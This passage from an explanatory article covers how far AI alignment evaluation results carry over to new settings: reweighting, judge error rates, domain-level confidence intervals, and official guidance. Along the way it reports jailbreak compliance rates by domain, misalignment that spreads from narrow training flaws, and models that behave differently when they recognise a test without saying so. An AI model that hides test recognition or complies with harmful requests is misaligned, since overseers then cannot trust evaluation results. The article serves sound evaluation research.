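The formula is correct only if questions with the same features improve equally in both settings. Suppose the company's staff mention that they manage property for a living, and the trained assistant is more willing to help professionals. The improvement on each topic would then be smaller at the company, and the developer would have to add the user's profession to the features. Reynolds points to formal work on this problem by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. They use diagrams of how two settings differ to determine when an effect measured in one can be calculated for the other.

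The test must also include every combination of features that occurs in the new setting. If the company's staff ask about guarantors and the test has no such questions, reweighting can't supply the missing result.

The developer also has to know how common each feature is. It could count the topics in the company's past questions, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type may depend on the model's earlier responses. A landlord would stop asking once the baseline helped, but might rephrase the question several times if the trained assistant refused.

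Reweighting usually makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 answers per model and a perfect judge, the 95% margin of error is 2.2 points on the test's 10-point improvement and 2.8 points on the company's 4-point improvement. The company's margin is wider because 60% of its result depends on only 400 utility questions per model. Its interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the developer couldn't certify that the improvement there exceeds 3 points.

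If a developer publishes only the average improvement of 10 points, nobody else can do this calculation. Reynolds argues that a report must keep the detail that later claims will need, and suggests comparing the tested and intended settings on five points: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, some vendors of legal research tools advertised that the way they had built the tools kept them free of invented content. A later evaluation that Reynolds cites found invented content on more than 17% of queries.

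The conditions include technical details. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that trivial changes to a benchmark's set-up can reverse a reported result, because small adjustments to the prompt, the surrounding software or the limit on output length can noticeably improve performance. The company changes one of these conditions if it adds its own instructions to the assistant.

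### The judge's errors need a separate argument

Even if the improvement carries over exactly, the judge's error rates may not. Suppose the judge catches 96% of failures about locks, 86% about belongings and 66% about utilities. Its overall sensitivity is 90% on the baseline's test answers. On the baseline's answers to the company's questions, it would be 79%, even though the judge is no worse on any topic, because more of those failures are about utilities.

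The same formula applies with different weights. The judge's sensitivity depends on how common each feature is among failures, and its false-positive rate depends on how common each feature is among acceptable answers. The simplest solution is to correct each topic's failure rate using the judge's error rates on that topic, then reweight the corrected rates. This requires enough human labels for each topic and model.

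Topic may be enough to predict the model's behaviour but not the judge's accuracy, which can also change with an answer's style, its language and the law that applies. The developer therefore has to check the judge on labelled answers from the new setting, even when there is good reason to expect the same improvement there.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested judges on AI agents in two customer-service domains. Its authors don't expect figures such as the rate of disagreement to apply elsewhere, but they do expect one finding to carry over, which is that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure. This distinction is sensible because one setting is enough to show that a judge can make a certain mistake, but measuring how often it does so elsewhere requires a sample from there.

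Methods for checking an evaluation may not work in a new setting either. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tried its auditing method on a second benchmark for AI agents. The method compares an agent's result with a correct final state, but the second benchmark's software provided no way to construct one, so the paper limits its claim to the systems it evaluated.

### Why more prompts don't replace more domains

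Any set of test results fits several descriptions of what the model learned, a problem that Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If every test question is about locks, the results may show that the model no longer helps with unlawful evictions, or only that it no longer helps when a landlord mentions locks. Results from another thousand questions about locks would fit both descriptions equally well, but a few questions about heating could show which is right. The jailbreak defences that improved scores on one benchmark and barely changed them on the others show that the narrower description is sometimes right.

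*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour can vary between domains. Five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters received 20 harmful requests in each of seven domains, with each request sent three times. A judge scored how much harmful guidance each answer gave, and a score of at least 3 out of 5 counted as compliance. The last column shows the lowest and highest compliance rates among narrower subjects within each domain.

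| Domain | Compliance | Range within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 3–47% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0–38% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3–67% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 3–47% |
| Labour | 49.7% | 0–84% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 37–87% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 73–93% |

The mean of the seven rates is 41.6%. If the 2,100 answers were independent and the claim covered only these domains, the 95% margin would be about 2 points. For a claim about domains in general, each domain counts as one observation. The seven rates have a standard deviation of 27.3 points, which gives a margin of

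2.45 × 27.3 / √7 ≈ 25 points,

where 2.45 is the usual multiplier for seven observations. More prompts would make each domain's rate more precise, but the differences between domains would remain, so the margin would stay at about 25 points. Reducing it to 5 would take nearly 120 domains with a similar spread.

Even this calculation assumes a random sample of domains. Bugaud deliberately chose domains that differed in how clearly criminal law covers them and how often they were likely to appear in training data, which may have made the spread wider than in a random sample. The interval from 16% to 67% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all domains, though its width shows how little seven domains can establish. Bugaud doesn't claim that a new domain would fall within the observed range.

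Whether a developer can certify an improvement depends on how much the change varies between domains. The change may vary less than the rates themselves, because each domain is compared with itself. Bugaud didn't test any model before and after training, but the difference between two of the models can illustrate the calculation. DeepSeek R1 complied 7 points less often than Mistral Nemo on average. If every answer is counted separately, the margin of error on this difference is about 6 points, small enough to exclude zero. It rises to about 10 points when each domain counts as one observation, so zero can no longer be excluded.

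The gap between these two models ranged from 22 points in DeepSeek's favour on labour to 9 points in Mistral's favour in another domain. Predicting the labour gap from the average of the other six domains would have given about 4 points. Developers can check their own results the same way, by leaving out one domain at a time and seeing how well the others predict it.

The range of compliance rates within labour also shows how the reweighting formula can fail. The models never complied with requests about exploiting migrants, but they complied with 84% of those about monitoring workers. A developer who treated "labour" as a single feature would badly misjudge compliance in a setting where most requests were about monitoring. Narrower features would help, but the developer would need enough test questions for each one.

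The study has no human labels, which Bugaud calls its most significant limitation. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five tested models. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, regraded 140 answers and agreed with Gemma on whether the model had complied in 95% of them (kappa 0.90), but the two judges may share blind spots.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole spread. If the true rate were 42% in every domain, the judge would have to miss at least 65% of the failures on trafficking and wrongly flag at least 75% of the acceptable answers on surveillance. The domains therefore probably differ, but their exact rates are uncertain and depend heavily on the cut-off. Counting scores of 2 or more as compliance raises the mean to 53%, while counting only scores of 4 or more lowers it to 14%.

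Bugaud repeated the test on five newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Average compliance was about 5%, perhaps partly because of Copilot's own instructions and filters. Compliance was again highest for science fraud (16%) and surveillance (9%), and the models never complied on trafficking, corruption or elections. The margin of error calculated from the seven domain averages is about 6 points, which is larger than the average.

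### Fifteen failure modes and 1,500 conversations

Behavioural audits have the same problem, since many conversations may cover only a few types of failure. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted from training data whether fine-tuning on it would make a model misaligned, and used the predictions to remove suspect examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a set of ordinary chats: the full set, a random half, a set filtered by a language-model classifier, and a set filtered by the same kind of classifier that also used the predictions.

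They then audited each version with Petri, using GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Each audit covered 15 failure modes with 100 scenarios each, for a total of 1,500 conversations. The judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. The fine-tuned versions averaged 0.09 to 0.21 points worse, with the prediction-filtered version closest to the original.

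If the 1,500 conversations were independent, their number would make even such small differences fairly precise. But conversations about the same failure mode tend to give similar results, so they carry less information, as correlated judges do. With n conversations per failure mode and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

With 100 conversations per failure mode, a correlation of only 0.06 makes the variance 6.9 times as large and the interval 2.6 times as wide. A correlation of 0.10 makes the interval 3.3 times as wide.

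Chen, Lee and colleagues found increases of this size, 2.6 to 3.3 times, when they recalculated the intervals by resampling whole failure modes instead of single conversations. The 1,500 conversations were therefore equivalent to only about 140 to 220 independent ones. With the wider intervals, none of the four versions differed clearly from the original model. For the prediction-filtered version, the interval ran from 0.20 points better to 0.40 points worse.

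Comparisons between two fine-tuned versions were more precise because both faced the same scenarios. The prediction-filtered version scored 0.12 points better than the one trained on a random half of the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. The filtered version was not clearly better than the one trained on all the data, so the researchers don't claim that filtering helped in the audit.

The interval a developer should use depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the 15 failure modes in the audit, the developer can treat them as fixed and allow only for the choice of scenarios and the variation between runs. If it extends to other failure modes, the developer should use the wider interval. This choice can change the conclusion. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) compared models and found that some pairs differed significantly on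 the benchmark's own questions but not when the claim extended to the wider population of similar questions.

The ranking of the filtered and unfiltered versions also changed with the length of the audit. In conversations of up to 30 turns, the prediction-filtered version scored 0.09 points worse than the original model, and the unfiltered version scored 0.13 points worse. With a limit of 10 turns, the filtered version scored 0.31 points worse and the unfiltered version 0.26, so filtering looked slightly harmful. The 10-turn audits covered the versions unevenly, and the researchers interpret the result as no effect, not a reversal.

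They suggest that short conversations may not put enough pressure on a model to bring out what it learned in fine-tuning. But the increase over the original model was larger in the shorter audits, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. The differences are probably too small to need an explanation, but a developer who had run only one length would have reported whichever order it produced. A test should therefore also match the intended use in conversation length.

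### What a developer can say without assumptions

Without knowing how the trained model behaves in untested settings, a developer can still calculate the best and worst possible overall result. Let c be the share of use that the tested settings cover, D the improvement there, b the baseline's failure rate in the rest, and u the trained model's unknown failure rate in the rest. Then

overall improvement = c × D + (1 − c) × (b − u).

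Suppose the tested settings cover 60% of the rental assistant's use, and failures there fell from 20% to 10%. Suppose the baseline also failed 20% of the time in the other 40% of use. The improvement in the tested settings lowers the overall failure rate by 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points. If the trained assistant never fails in the other settings, the overall rate falls by 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points. If it always fails there, the overall rate rises by 0.4 × 80 − 6 = 26 points.

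The worst case is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption or more data. Without either, the developer could guarantee an overall improvement only if the tested settings made up more than 89% of use, because the model could lose 80 points elsewhere while gaining only 10 in the tested settings.

If the developer assumes that training did no harm elsewhere, the overall gain is at least 6 points. This figure doesn't account for uncertainty in the tested settings, where the interval for the improvement ran from 4.8 to 15.2 points with PPI++ and 200 labels per model. At the lower end of that interval, the overall gain is at least 0.6 × 4.8 = 2.9 points, just short of the developer's 3-point margin.

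Assuming that training does no harm in other settings is often reasonable, but not automatically safe. The forecasting study builds on the finding that training on data with a narrow flaw can make a model misaligned much more broadly. Training that reduces one failure could also teach the assistant a habit that causes others, such as trusting anyone who claims to be a professional.

A small sample from the untested settings is much more useful than the assumption. Suppose people label 60 random answers from the trained assistant in those settings and find 12 failures. The failure rate there is then at most about 30%, at 95% confidence. If the other figures are exact, the worst overall result is a gain of 6 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, rather than a loss of 26. A 2-point gain is still too small to certify.

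### What official guidance asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for AI developers, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which summarises an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter. In its own guide, the Network defines external validity as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. It asks evaluators to match real-world conditions as far as is practical, including prompt format, interaction style and task complexity.

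The guide also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, without mentioning that it has recognised one. Reweighting the test questions cannot correct for this, because all of them were asked in a test. If training made the assistant better at recognising tests, its failure rate could fall in the evaluation but stay the same for landlords.

For automated scoring, the guide recommends validating the judge on a representative sample, checking its scores for bias, and considering whether a fixed scoring rule could replace it. It also suggests using prediction-powered inference to make the results more reliable. But the guide doesn't cover propensity tests, refusal tests, or the interpretation of results, so a developer could follow all of its advice and still not know how far a claim about alignment extends.

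American guidance is voluntary and still in draft. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists external validity among the principles for designing a test and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. The draft concentrates on what models can do, but presents many of its practices as also applying to other properties, such as robustness.

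The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, because one agent may always fail on the same tasks while another with the same average score fails on different tasks each time. This difference also matters for broader claims, because if failures always occur on the same kinds of task, a developer can predict the failure rate in a new setting from how common those tasks are there.

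In August 2026, NIST published another draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Such an evaluation could give the student-housing company better evidence about its own use than a general benchmark would. It would provide less evidence about other companies, and their results would be harder to combine if each built a different test.

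Other guidance focuses on how to word the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for evaluation reports, asks evaluators to name the uses and groups of people that a test represents poorly, and to explain how this limits the conclusions. For the rental assistant, the report might say that the test included no questions from letting agents and none about property outside England.

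### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer with limited evidence can still make a useful claim by keeping it narrow. The table lists possible claims about the rental assistant from narrowest to broadest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The judge flags fewer of the trained model's answers to the test questions | Verdicts from one fixed judge on both models' answers |
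| The trained model fails less often on the test questions | Human labels on a random sample of each model's answers |
| It fails less often on new questions from landlords in England | Random questions from these landlords, kept out of training and selection, and an interval that allows for the choice of questions |
| It fails less often at the student-housing company | Either a test on the company's questions, or results reweighted by topic with evidence that only the topic matters; in both cases, the judge's error rates on the company's questions |
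| It fails less often in each of five listed countries | A separate test in each country, with labels from people who know its law |
| It fails less often across all of its current use | The share of use that each tested setting covers, and a labelled sample or worst-case calculation for the rest |
| It fails less often, on average, in domains that nobody has tested | A random sample of many domains, with the improvement and the judge's errors measured in each, and an interval that treats each domain as one observation |
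| It is better aligned in general | Broad random samples of both domains and types of failure, human labels for each, and a test that helpfulness has not fallen by more than a set margin |
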